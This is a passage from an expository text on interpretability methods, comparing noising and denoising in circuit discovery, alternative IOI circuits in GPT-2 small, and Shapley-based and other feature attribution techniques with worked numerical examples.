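Noising corrupts one edge in a normal run, which measures the edge's leave-one-out score. Denoising restores one edge in a corrupted run, which measures its add-one-in score with the corrupted run as the baseline. The two methods can therefore disagree for the same reason that leave-one-out and add-one-in scores can.

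In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out which connections each approach can find. They describe circuits using three kinds of "gate", each consisting of a component and the edges that feed it. AND and OR gates work like the earlier AND and OR cases, while each edge of an ADDER gate contributes separately.

A one-layer transformer built to illustrate the gates has two heads that each output 1 and a final function that acts on their sum x. With max(0, x − 1), the output is 1 only if both heads are intact, which makes an AND gate. With 1 − max(0, 1 − x), either head is enough, which makes an OR gate. For the ADDER gate, one head outputs 1.5 instead and the final function returns the sum unchanged, so the output is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2.5, depending on which heads are intact.

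The results for a gate with two incoming edges also depend on whether the method tests each edge separately, as EAP does, or in sequence, as ACDC does.

| Gate | Noising, separately | Noising, in sequence | Denoising, separately | Denoising, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Finds both edges | Finds both | Finds neither | Finds one |
| OR | Finds neither | Finds one | Finds both | Finds both |
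| ADDER | Finds both | Finds both | Finds both | Finds both |

Sequential denoising misses one edge of an AND gate for the same reason that ACDC misses one edge of an OR gate. Restoring the first edge alone has no effect, so the search treats it as unimportant and leaves it restored. Restoring the second edge as well changes the output, so the search adds only the second edge to the circuit.

The ADDER row applies when each edge's effect exceeds the threshold. In the earlier example with two separate contributions of 0.5, the effect of the first deletion was below the threshold, so sequential noising would find only one of the edges.

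### Combining the two directions

Chen, Yang and colleagues propose running both tests, noising and denoising, on every edge. Their version of ACDC adds the two resulting changes and deletes the edge only if the sum is below the threshold.

In both the OR and AND cases, each component's leave-one-out and add-one-in scores sum to 1, so the search keeps every edge in any order. For two components, this sum is exactly twice the Shapley value. The correspondence is looser in their experiments, because they measure noising by divergence from the normal run and denoising by divergence from the corrupted run.

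The sum doesn't show which kind of gate an edge belongs to. To find out, Chen, Yang and colleagues build one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They assign edges found only by noising to AND gates, edges found only by denoising to OR gates, and edges found by both to ADDER gates. The two circuits need to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, for example, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the rule will wrongly assign them to AND gates.

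This rule works for methods that test edges separately, but it can mislabel edges in sequential searches. In an OR gate with two edges, sequential noising finds one edge and denoising finds both. The rule then labels the edge in both circuits as ADDER and the other as OR, even though the two are interchangeable.

One-at-a-time tests can also miss components when gates are nested. The glove example needs C and at least one of A and B, and A and B each score 0 in both directions. Chen, Yang and colleagues exclude such cases from their proofs by assuming that each gate feeds the output directly.

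They tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with IOI, the task about years, and a grammar task in which the model chooses between words like "herself" and "themselves". They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Deleting the combined circuit from the full model damaged performance more than deleting the circuit found by noising alone, which means the combined circuit included more of the mechanism. The improvement was largest for EAP, which misses OR gates entirely when it uses noising alone.

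The combined method also made circuits from repeated searches more similar. Chen, Yang and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that appeared in only one circuit of a pair. For ACDC on IOI with 1,000 edges per circuit, the combined method reduced this count by about 22 on average. This gain is small, since two circuits of that size could differ by up to 2,000 edges. The reduction was about 90 for Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

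Circuits found by combining noising and denoising generally reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found by noising alone, except with EAP, where the combined circuits did better. Similar performance is expected, since one edge of an OR gate is enough to reproduce its output. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

The gates seem to reflect the roles of heads in the IOI circuit. The edges of an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles, such as one that detects a repeated name and another that attends to the previous token. The edges of an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role. The relative numbers of gates are less informative because they depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges.

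### Two subgraphs with almost no edges in common

A search might return different circuits because it is unreliable, so Chen, Jin and colleagues looked directly for different circuits that do the same task. They used DiscoGP, which gives every edge a trainable switch and adjusts the switches by gradient descent. It looks for a small set of edges that performs the task when all other edges are set to zero, and whose removal makes the full model fail. After finding one such set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

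On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two subgraphs with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the correct name above the other name on every prompt. They shared only 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either (4.1%).

Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and the real subgraphs share about twice as many. Without the penalty, two searches with different random seeds gave an overlap of 18.5%.

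The overlap is 64.2% if we count components instead of edges. But each subgraph uses around 70% of the components, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%, so the 64.2% overlap is only weak evidence that the two subgraphs rely on the same components.

Deleting the first subgraph from the full model reduced accuracy to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges were still there. If the subgraphs were two independent routes to the answer, like the edges of an OR gate, the second should still have been able to do the task. Either some of the 96 edges they share are essential to both, or other parts of the network interfere with the second subgraph once the first is gone.

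Other results from the same paper favour the first explanation. Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated the penalised search until they had 20 subgraphs. Only 11 edges appeared in all of them, but those 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and just three achieved 86.7%. The subgraphs differ in hundreds of edges but share a few that account for much of the behaviour. Even those three are not strictly necessary, since the team found working subgraphs without them when it treated the two possible name orders as separate tasks.

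Measuring success by accuracy also makes alternative circuits easier to find, because a subgraph only has to rank one name above the other, and it can do so with a much smaller logit difference than the full model's. Suppose four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to a logit difference that starts at −4, so the full model's logit difference is 6. The first and last edges together give +1, and so do the middle two. These pairs share no edges and both give the right answer, although no edge affects any other's contribution.

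Chen, Jin and colleagues found that a stricter training objective made the IOI circuits produced by Edge Pruning more alike, but still far from identical. When they trained circuits only to choose the right name, the two least similar overlapped by 6.4%. When they trained them to match the full model's predictions over its whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%.

They also argue mathematically that alternatives should be common. If edge contributions add up, every set of s edges produces some total output. A model with E edges has so many such sets that two of them must produce nearly the same total whenever

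C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ,

where C(E, s) is the number of sets of s edges, B limits the size of one edge's contribution, δ is the difference we are willing to ignore and D is the number of output values. With a stronger version of this condition, the two sets can also have little overlap.

This argument shows that two sets of edges can match each other, but not that either matches the full model. Chen, Jin and colleagues assume that the reduced models' outputs stay close to those of the original model. They also ignore normalisation and treat edge effects as approximately linear, so their proof cannot be used to determine how much of the variety in real circuits comes from interactions.

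### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a task has no single circuit, and that several are already active in the intact model, unlike backup heads that take over after an ablation. Their tests support the first claim better than the second. A subgraph that works when everything else is set to zero could also work in the intact model, but the test doesn't show how much the intact model relies on it. Oskin found that zeroing the rest can also make a subgraph look more effective than it is.

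Bayat Makou and colleagues question whether different sets of edges amount to different mechanisms. Their paper shares an author, Jingcheng Niu, with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, varying the words in the prompts instead of the order of removal.

In the word-copying task, each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the words from four bands, grouped by their frequency in the training data, and mixed the bands in a fifth condition. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, sampling new words each time.

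Circuits from the same band overlapped by 39% to 80% on average, depending on the model. Circuits from different bands overlapped by 1 to 3 percentage points less. This difference was statistically reliable and could suggest that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether edges that appeared in only one of the five conditions were specialised for that condition. They started with the edges that appeared in all five and added those that appeared in only one. If the added edges handled rare words, for example, they should mainly improve performance on rare words. But the average improvement on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as on the edges' own condition. Only 1% to 2% of the added edges appeared in all three extractions from their condition.

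The circuits also had more in common than the edges that appeared in all of them. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. A search may drop a useful edge in one run and keep it in another, so counting only the edges that appear in every circuit can miss a shared mechanism.

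In a more direct test, they took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt and put it into a run on another prompt. In the four larger models, at the layer where this worked best, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. It made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

To check whether these tests can detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue and use a memorised table when given another. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms when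 they exist.

Their explanation for the varying circuits resembles the example with two redundant edges. If several edges are individually dispensable, a sequential search has to keep some and discard others. Small differences between prompts can change which edges it keeps, and each deletion changes the results of later tests. Changing the order of removal could also change which edges remain, although Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test this.

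Their results do not settle what the two IOI subgraphs are doing. Those subgraphs overlap far less than the copying circuits do, and Chen, Jin and colleagues deliberately reduced their overlap. Nobody has shown that the subgraphs pass information in interchangeable forms, as the copying circuits do. The edges shared by all 20 IOI subgraphs suggest a common mechanism, but they are weaker evidence than the tests on the copying task.

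Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a search might return different circuits. The search may be unstable, several small subgraphs may each reproduce the behaviour, or the model may contain several working routes. Most of their evidence fits either of the last two explanations. They say researchers would have to ablate several circuits in a targeted way to tell these two apart. Deleting the first IOI subgraph is a partial version of this test, and the model's failure afterwards is evidence against a fully independent second route.

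## Do attributions to input features fail in the same way?

One-at-a-time and sequential scores fail for inputs just as they do for components, because the arithmetic is the same for words, pixels or table columns as for attention heads. Inputs pose a further problem because they are often correlated, so the remaining inputs can reveal the value of a missing one. Researchers disagree about what the model should receive in place of the missing input.

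The simplest method is occlusion, which replaces one feature with a fixed baseline value, for example by greying out part of a photograph, and records the change in the output. These changes are leave-one-out scores. Gevaert and Saeys place occlusion in the same family as LOCO, which retrains the model without the feature and measures the loss over a whole dataset.

### A boy on the Titanic

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict whether a Titanic passenger survived, given their age, sex and ticket class. For a two-year-old boy in second class, the model predicted a 96.4% probability of survival. The average prediction was about 41%, which leaves 55.6 percentage points to explain.

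A break-down plot attributes this difference to the features in sequence. It starts from the average prediction, and each bar shows the change when one more feature is set to the boy's value.

| Method | Sex | Class | Age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-down: sex, class, age | −19.0 | −6.6 | +81.2 | 55.6 |
| Break-down: sex, age, class | −19.0 | +48.0 | +26.6 | 55.6 |
| SHAP | −9 | +24 | +41 | 56 |

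Travelling in second class lowers the boy's predicted chance of survival in one order and raises it in the other. Both figures are correct. When class is added before age, its bar shows the effect of second class for a male of unknown age, who would usually be an adult. When class is added last, its bar compares this boy with two-year-old boys in general, and most children travelled in third class.

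The bars for age and class each change by 54.6 points between the two orders, which is the size of their interaction once the model has been given the passenger's sex. The leave-one-out scores for age and class, 81.2 and 48.0, sum to 129 points, more than twice the total.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It applies the Shapley value to a single prediction, so each feature's score is the average of its break-down bars over all orders. The SHAP scores for the boy sum to the right total, but the +24 for class doesn't show that the effect of class can change sign.

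Gosiewska and Biecek propose showing the interaction instead of dividing it. Their method, iBreakDown, works as follows.

1. Measure the effect of fixing each feature alone, which is its add-one-in score.
2. Measure the effect of fixing each pair together, and subtract the two separate effects to get the pair's interaction.
3. Rank the features and pairs by the absolute size of these effects and interactions.
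4. Go down the list and add each feature or pair to the plot, skipping any that includes a feature already there. A pair gets a single bar.

For the boy, age and class share a bar of +53.5. The bars must still sum to 55.6, which leaves about +2 for sex, compared with −19.0 when sex came first. With a joint bar, the order of age and class no longer matters, but the result still depends on whether sex comes before or after the pair, because sex interacts with them. The joint bar also combines the separate effects of age and class with their interaction, a limitation that Gosiewska and Biecek acknowledge.

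They then applied iBreakDown to 5,600 predictions, 50 from each of four models on 28 datasets. They report that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables come to 36%. By those counts, the share was 51% for random forests. For boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, it was 15%, 33% and 46% with trees of depth 1, 2 and 3.

Trees of depth 1 use one feature each, so their sum should contain no interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the 15% to correlations in the data. The scale could also be responsible, because boosted classifiers usually sum their trees as log-odds and then convert the total to a probability. As with logit differences, that conversion can create interactions even when the sum has none.

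### Two inputs that say the same thing

Age and class are synergistic for this boy. Redundant inputs cause the opposite error in leave-one-out scores, and *MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent case. ModelLens learns from 1.62 million past evaluation results to predict which of about 47,000 published AI models will do best on a new dataset, without running any of them on it. Its inputs include each model's identifier, name and written description, and each dataset's identifier and description.

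Cai and colleagues scored these five inputs by removing each one from the full system (leave-one-out) and by averaging its marginal contribution over different subsets of the inputs (Shapley). A model's name and description each helped considerably alone, but each added less when the other was present. This is plausible, since a name like "Llama-3.1-8B" already gives the model's family and size. The leave-one-out scores left out this overlap because each text could partly replace the other, whereas the Shapley scores included it for both texts.

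Shapley scores alone don't distinguish redundant inputs from independent ones, so the evidence of redundancy comes from comparing them with leave-one-out scores. If two redundant inputs interact only with each other, each one's Shapley value exceeds its leave-one-out score by half the overlap.

### What does the model receive when a feature is missing?

A break-down plot needs the average prediction for a passenger whose sex is known but whose age is not. The random forest cannot leave the age blank, so the researcher has to supply ages from somewhere. Marginal fill-in draws them from all passengers:

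v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where x_S are the known values, X_rest are the missing features drawn at random from the data, and E is the average over those draws. Conditional fill-in draws them only from passengers who match the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Many papers call these "interventional" and "observational". They give the same result if the features are independent. Inside a network, resample ablation resembles marginal fill-in because it draws the replacement without regard to the rest of the prompt.

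A small example shows the difference. Suppose two yes-or-no features always match, so the only inputs that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1), each half the time. Model f outputs the second feature and ignores the first, as in an example from *Shapley Explanations*, a review of these methods. Model g is the same except that it outputs 3 for (1, 0), which never occurs. Both models output 1 for (1, 1), and we want to explain that output.

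| Model and fill-in | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Shapley, feature 1 | Shapley, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| g, marginal | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| f or g, conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Marginal fill-in calculates v({1}) by keeping the first feature at 1 and drawing the second from the data, so half of the draws give the impossible input (1, 0). This doesn't distort the scores for f, and the unread feature correctly gets 0. With g, the impossible input changes both scores, even though f and g behave identically on all real data.

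Conditional fill-in never uses an impossible input, so it gives both models the same scores. But it gives f's first feature a score of 0.25 even though f never uses that feature, because its value reveals the value of the other one.

Conditional fill-in also makes the features of f appear to interact, even though f is additive. Whichever feature comes first gets 0.5 and the other gets 0, as in the OR case, and both leave-one-out scores are 0. The apparent interaction comes entirely from the correlation in the data, so under conditional fill-in, scores that change with the order are not evidence that the features interact in the model. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same kind of false interaction for linear models with two correlated, normally distributed features.

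### The case against Shapley explanations

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two a catch-22. Marginal fill-in forces the model to extrapolate. If a dataset's third column is the product of the first two, drawing the third separately will almost always give a row that breaks this rule. The model has learned little about such rows, but its outputs on them affect the explanation.

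Someone could exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that one SHAP algorithm generates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair. Model g above shows how this is possible.

Conditional fill-in requires the researcher to estimate how the features depend on one another, for up to 2ᵈ subsets of the d features. The scores also depend on which features the researcher lists. Adding an exact copy of a feature changes every feature's score, as it did with copied components, even if the model's predictions stay the same. If one of the copies is a sensitive attribute and the other is not, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different results.

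The standard software adds to the confusion because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, estimates them with marginal averages.

Other objections apply even when the features are independent. Suppose a model multiplies d independent features, each with mean zero. The value function is zero unless all the features are known, so each feature's Shapley value is 1/d of the output. For the input (10, 1, 0.5), the output is 5 and each feature gets 5/3, although 10 is 20 times as large as 0.5.

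A person also can't learn from a positive score which way to change a feature. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature scores +2. Any change in x would lower this output, though the person might conclude from the positive score that a higher x would be better still.

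Kumar and colleagues also argue that people explain an event by contrasting it with a particular alternative. SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may not correspond to any real case, and averages over many further comparisons. They borrow an example about beetles whose wings grow long if the temperature is right and the beetle has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. The example has the same structure as the glove game, so the Shapley value would give the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. Whether this split is a defect depends on whether the reader wants a short explanation or a full division of credit.

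### "It depends on the question"

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the two kinds of fill-in suit different questions. Marginal fill-in is "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses, while conditional fill-in is "true to the data" because it preserves the correlations between features.

For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). Chen, Janizek and colleagues use the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ with every input equal to 1 and every mean equal to 0, so the marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the conditional scores are 1, 2.4 and 2.6, because the correlation moves 0.4 of the credit from x₃ to x₂.

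One model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years among 25,535 people in a health survey. Body mass index, which was not an input, scored zero with marginal fill-in. Conditional fill-in gave it some importance and reduced the importance of the other features, because it correlates with them.

Conditional scores can help or hinder a fairness audit because they can credit features the model doesn't use. *Shapley Explanations* describes a moving company whose hiring model uses only the applicant's gender. If gender correlates with lifting capacity, conditional scores credit both and make the model look less biased than it is. But if a lender's model uses postcodes and does not take race as an input, conditional scores can reveal that postcodes act as a proxy for race, while marginal scores give race zero.

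Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested each side of their argument on one task. In the first, they trained a model on loan data, ranked the features behind each applicant's predicted risk of default, and set the top-ranked features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because they measured risk in log-odds, and their model is linear in log-odds. A feature's marginal score therefore equals the change from setting that feature to its average.

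The other task was to find genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. The gene measurements came from leukaemia patients, but the drug response was simulated and depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a Lasso, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking because it also credited genes that the model had left out.

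However, marginal scores from an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional scores. So even for a question about the data, changing the model may work better than changing how removed features are filled in.

Marginal and conditional fill-in don't necessarily answer questions about cause and effect in the world. *Shapley Explanations* distinguishes two questions that a loan applicant might ask. "What if I say my income is higher?" is about the model, and marginal fill-in suits it. "What if I earn more?" is about the world, where a higher income might also increase the applicant's savings. For questions of the second kind, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) draws the missing features as they would be if someone had set the known features to their values. The resulting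 scores include indirect effects, like the one through savings. Marginal scores omit indirect effects, while conditional scores can reflect correlations that are not effects. The causal method requires the researcher to supply causal knowledge.

The reply by Chen, Janizek and colleagues is convincing on the choice of fill-in, since a researcher who states the question can usually see which average fits it. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes that choice as a source of controversy. The reply also does not address the objections about products, changes of direction and contrasts, none of which depend on correlated features.

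### What functional ANOVA adds

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a model into a constant, a function of each feature, a function of each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

When v(S) is the model's output averaged over the features outside S, the interaction term d(S) is the effect f_S of the set S. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) shows that SHAP scores split each of these terms equally among the features in S.

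A Shapley value describes the model at one input, whereas the function f_S in the decomposition shows how a joint effect varies across inputs. If the features are independent, the variances of the effects sum to the variance of the output, so a researcher can measure how much of that variance comes from interactions.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂. The x₁ term has a variance of 1 and the interaction term, 2x₁x₂, has a variance of 4, so the interaction accounts for 80% of the variance of f.

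| Input | Output | Effect of x₁ | Joint effect | Shapley, x₁ | Shapley, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

For the input (1, −1), x₁ has a Shapley value of zero because its own effect and its half of the joint effect cancel. Yet flipping x₁ would change the output from −1 to 1. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows more generally that a relevant feature can score zero while an irrelevant one does not. Looking at the effects separately reveals such a cancellation. It also shows why the features in Kumar and colleagues' product model score equally, since the model's only effect is the joint effect of all its features.

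Functional ANOVA still requires a definition of a missing feature. Fumagalli and colleagues derive separate versions for a fixed baseline, marginal fill-in and conditional fill-in. Even with a fixed baseline, the size of the interaction depends on the value chosen. For the function x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the interaction is 6 with a baseline of (0, 0) and 2 with a baseline of (1, 1).

Correlated features also break the simple division of variance, because the effects vary together. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) and *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) use decompositions designed for dependent features. Dividing each effect equally among the features involved then gives another set of Shapley values, which match SHAP's if the features are independent.

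Herren and colleagues are cautious about the practical benefits. Functional ANOVA comes from a field that studies slow physical simulations with few inputs. Machine-learning models run quickly but may have thousands of inputs, too many for anyone to inspect every joint effect.

### Integrated gradients

A neural network's inputs can usually change gradually, so a researcher doesn't have to switch each feature from missing to present in one step. Integrated gradients moves all the features together, in a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input x. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, give the score of feature i as

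IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves along a line from b to x. The integral averages the gradient for feature i along this line, and multiplying that average by the feature's change from b to x gives the feature's contribution. The contributions sum to f(x) − f(b) because together they account for all of the change in the output.

Sequential attribution with a fixed baseline also follows a path from b to x, but it changes one feature at a time. Baniecki and colleagues use the function x₁ + x₁x₂² to compare how methods divide a joint effect. The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 2 at the input (1, 1).

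| Path | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average of these two (Shapley) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

The joint term x₁x₂² contributes 1 to the output. The Shapley value divides this equally between x₁ and x₂, while integrated gradients gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, because x₂ is squared and the output is more sensitive to it along the line. All four rows satisfy the sum condition, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

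Changing the baseline changes the scores too. With a baseline of (0, 1), x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 0. With a baseline of (1, 0), the output rises only from 1 to 2, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. A feature that already equals its baseline value always scores zero, since xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. If the baseline for an image is solid black, black pixels get no credit even if the model relies on them to recognise a black cat.

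A researcher without a natural baseline can average the scores from several baselines, as SHAP users commonly do, but then has to decide which ones to include. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to a feature that the model never reads, because the gradient for that feature is always zero. Like marginal fill-in, it can evaluate the model on inputs that never occur, such as a blend of two images or a midpoint between two word vectors that doesn't correspond to any word.

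## What does disagreement between orders reveal about a model?

The order of a sequential attribution matters only if components interact. Comparing orders therefore tests whether v is additive, and the size of the disagreement shows how much credit depends on the order. But the comparison doesn't show how the components affect one another, and some of the disagreement can come from how researchers measure the behaviour or replace a removed component.

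### What a swap measures

Suppose a researcher restores the components in some order, then repeats the procedure with two neighbours, i and j, in each other's place. Let T be the set of components that come before both. Every other component still joins the same set as before, so only the scores of i and j can change. Moving i from just before j to just after it changes i's score by

I_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T),

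and changes j's score by the same amount in the opposite direction. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, call this quantity the interaction between i and j given T. It is the difference that j's presence makes to i's marginal contribution.

With only two components, T is empty, so the gap between the two orders equals the interaction term d({A, B}). This is −1 in the OR case and +1 in the AND case. With more components, I_ij(T) is the sum of d(S) over every set S that consists of i, j and zero or more members of T.

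Repeatedly swapping adjacent components can turn any order into any other, so all orders agree if and only if I_ij(T) is zero for every pair and every T, that is, when v is additive. Ten components form 45 pairs, each with 256 possible sets T, so there are 11,520 interactions to check.

Agreement between two particular orders proves much less. Suppose a behaviour depends on three components and is present (v = 1) when an odd number of them are intact, and absent (v = 0) otherwise.

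| Order of restoring | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| B, A, C | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The order A, B, C and its reverse give each component the same score, but swapping A and B changes both of their scores by 2.

### Contributions that cancel

The same rule with two components is called exclusive-or, because the behaviour is present when exactly one of them is intact. For example, two heads might each reverse the model's choice between two names, so that the model picks the right name with one head intact and the wrong name with neither or both. As the heads are restored one at a time, v goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

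| Procedure | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Sequential, A then B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sequential, B then A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both Shapley values are zero, so they correctly sum to the total effect of zero. Two useless components would also get zero, yet each of these components switches the behaviour on or off whether or not the other is present. The interaction term is −2, the lowest value a pair can have when v lies between 0 and 1.

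As a remedy, Chang and colleagues propose rewriting the Shapley value as a component's add-one-in score plus a weighted sum of its interactions with the other components, then discarding the negative interactions. In the exclusive-or case, A and B would each score 1.

One example from Chang and colleagues has two groups of four players, and each group produces as much as its best player can. The players in one group can produce 1, 1, 1 and 4, and those in the other can produce 6, 6, 6 and 7. The player who can produce 7 has a Shapley value of only 2.5, while the player who can produce 4 has 3.25. Chang and colleagues consider this an undervaluation, and their method gives these players 7 and 4 instead.

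No interaction in this example is positive, so their score is the add-one-in score, which measures what a player could do alone. The Shapley values also reflect how replaceable each player is. The group with the player who can produce 7 still produces 6 without that player, whereas the other group falls from 4 to 1 without its best player. The new scores no longer sum to the total, and in the exclusive-or case they would hide that A and B cancel each other out. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding negative interactions can mislead when a decrease in the output is meaningful in itself.

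### Three edges on one path

A published experiment on GPT-2 small shows how large the disagreement between orders can be. Chen, Jin and colleagues, who found the three edges that achieve 86.7% accuracy on IOI by themselves, also removed those edges from the full model in every combination. The edges form a single path:

- e₁ runs from the input to the first MLP layer.
- e₂ runs from that MLP layer to the value input of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero). The value input supplies the information that the head moves between tokens.
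- e₃ runs from head 10.7 to the output.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| e₁ | 99.9% |
| e₂ | 99.9% |
| e₃ | 99.8% |
| e₂ and e₃ | 31.6% |
| e₁ and e₃ | 31.4% |
| e₁ and e₂ | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The total effect is 68.8 percentage points, and the procedures divide it very differently.

| Procedure | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
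| Add-one-in | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Removing e₁, then e₂, then e₃ | 0.1 | 68.6 | 0.1 | 68.8 |
| Removing e₃, then e₂, then e₁ | 0.4 | 68.2 | 0.2 | 68.8 |
| Removing e₂, then e₁, then e₃ | 68.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 68.8 |
| Shapley | 23.0 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 68.8 |

Both one-at-a-time methods explain about 1% or less of the total, so a researcher who used either would dismiss all three edges. A sequential attribution gives almost all the credit to whichever edge comes second. The Shapley values correctly show that the edges are interchangeable and matter a lot, but three independent edges worth 23 points each would have the same values.

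The order e₁, e₂, e₃ and its reverse agree to within 0.4 points because e₂ is in the middle both times. Comparing them therefore misses the interaction, as in the odd-number example, but here in measurements of a real model. The one-at-a-time residuals, 68.4 and 68.1, do reveal it, since purely pairwise interactions would make them equal and opposite. Each pair has an interaction term of about +68 and the three edges together have one of −136.5, so in effect the model needs any two of the three.

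This result is strange for edges on one path. If the model depended on the path, cutting any one edge should break the behaviour, as in the AND case. If the model didn't need the path, cutting it in two places should be little worse than cutting it in one. Also, once e₃ is cut, head 10.7 can affect the output only through the few components that come after it, so it isn't clear why cutting e₂ as well should cause a 68-point drop.

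The size of the drop is also odd. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy as close to chance, but guessing would give 50%, so a model with 31% accuracy is systematically giving the wrong name. They use the measurements to argue that no single edge is indispensable, but don't explain why the second cut reduces accuracy so much more than the first. Someone should repeat the experiment, preferably with logit differences, before basing a theory on it.

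### Every combination of ten heads

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over prompts with unrelated names, left the rest of the model running, and recorded the average logit difference over 30 prompts. They repeated this with five random selections of prompts.

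The ten heads cover five roles in the IOI circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads help detect that a name has already appeared, and induction heads rely on previous-token heads to do so. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.

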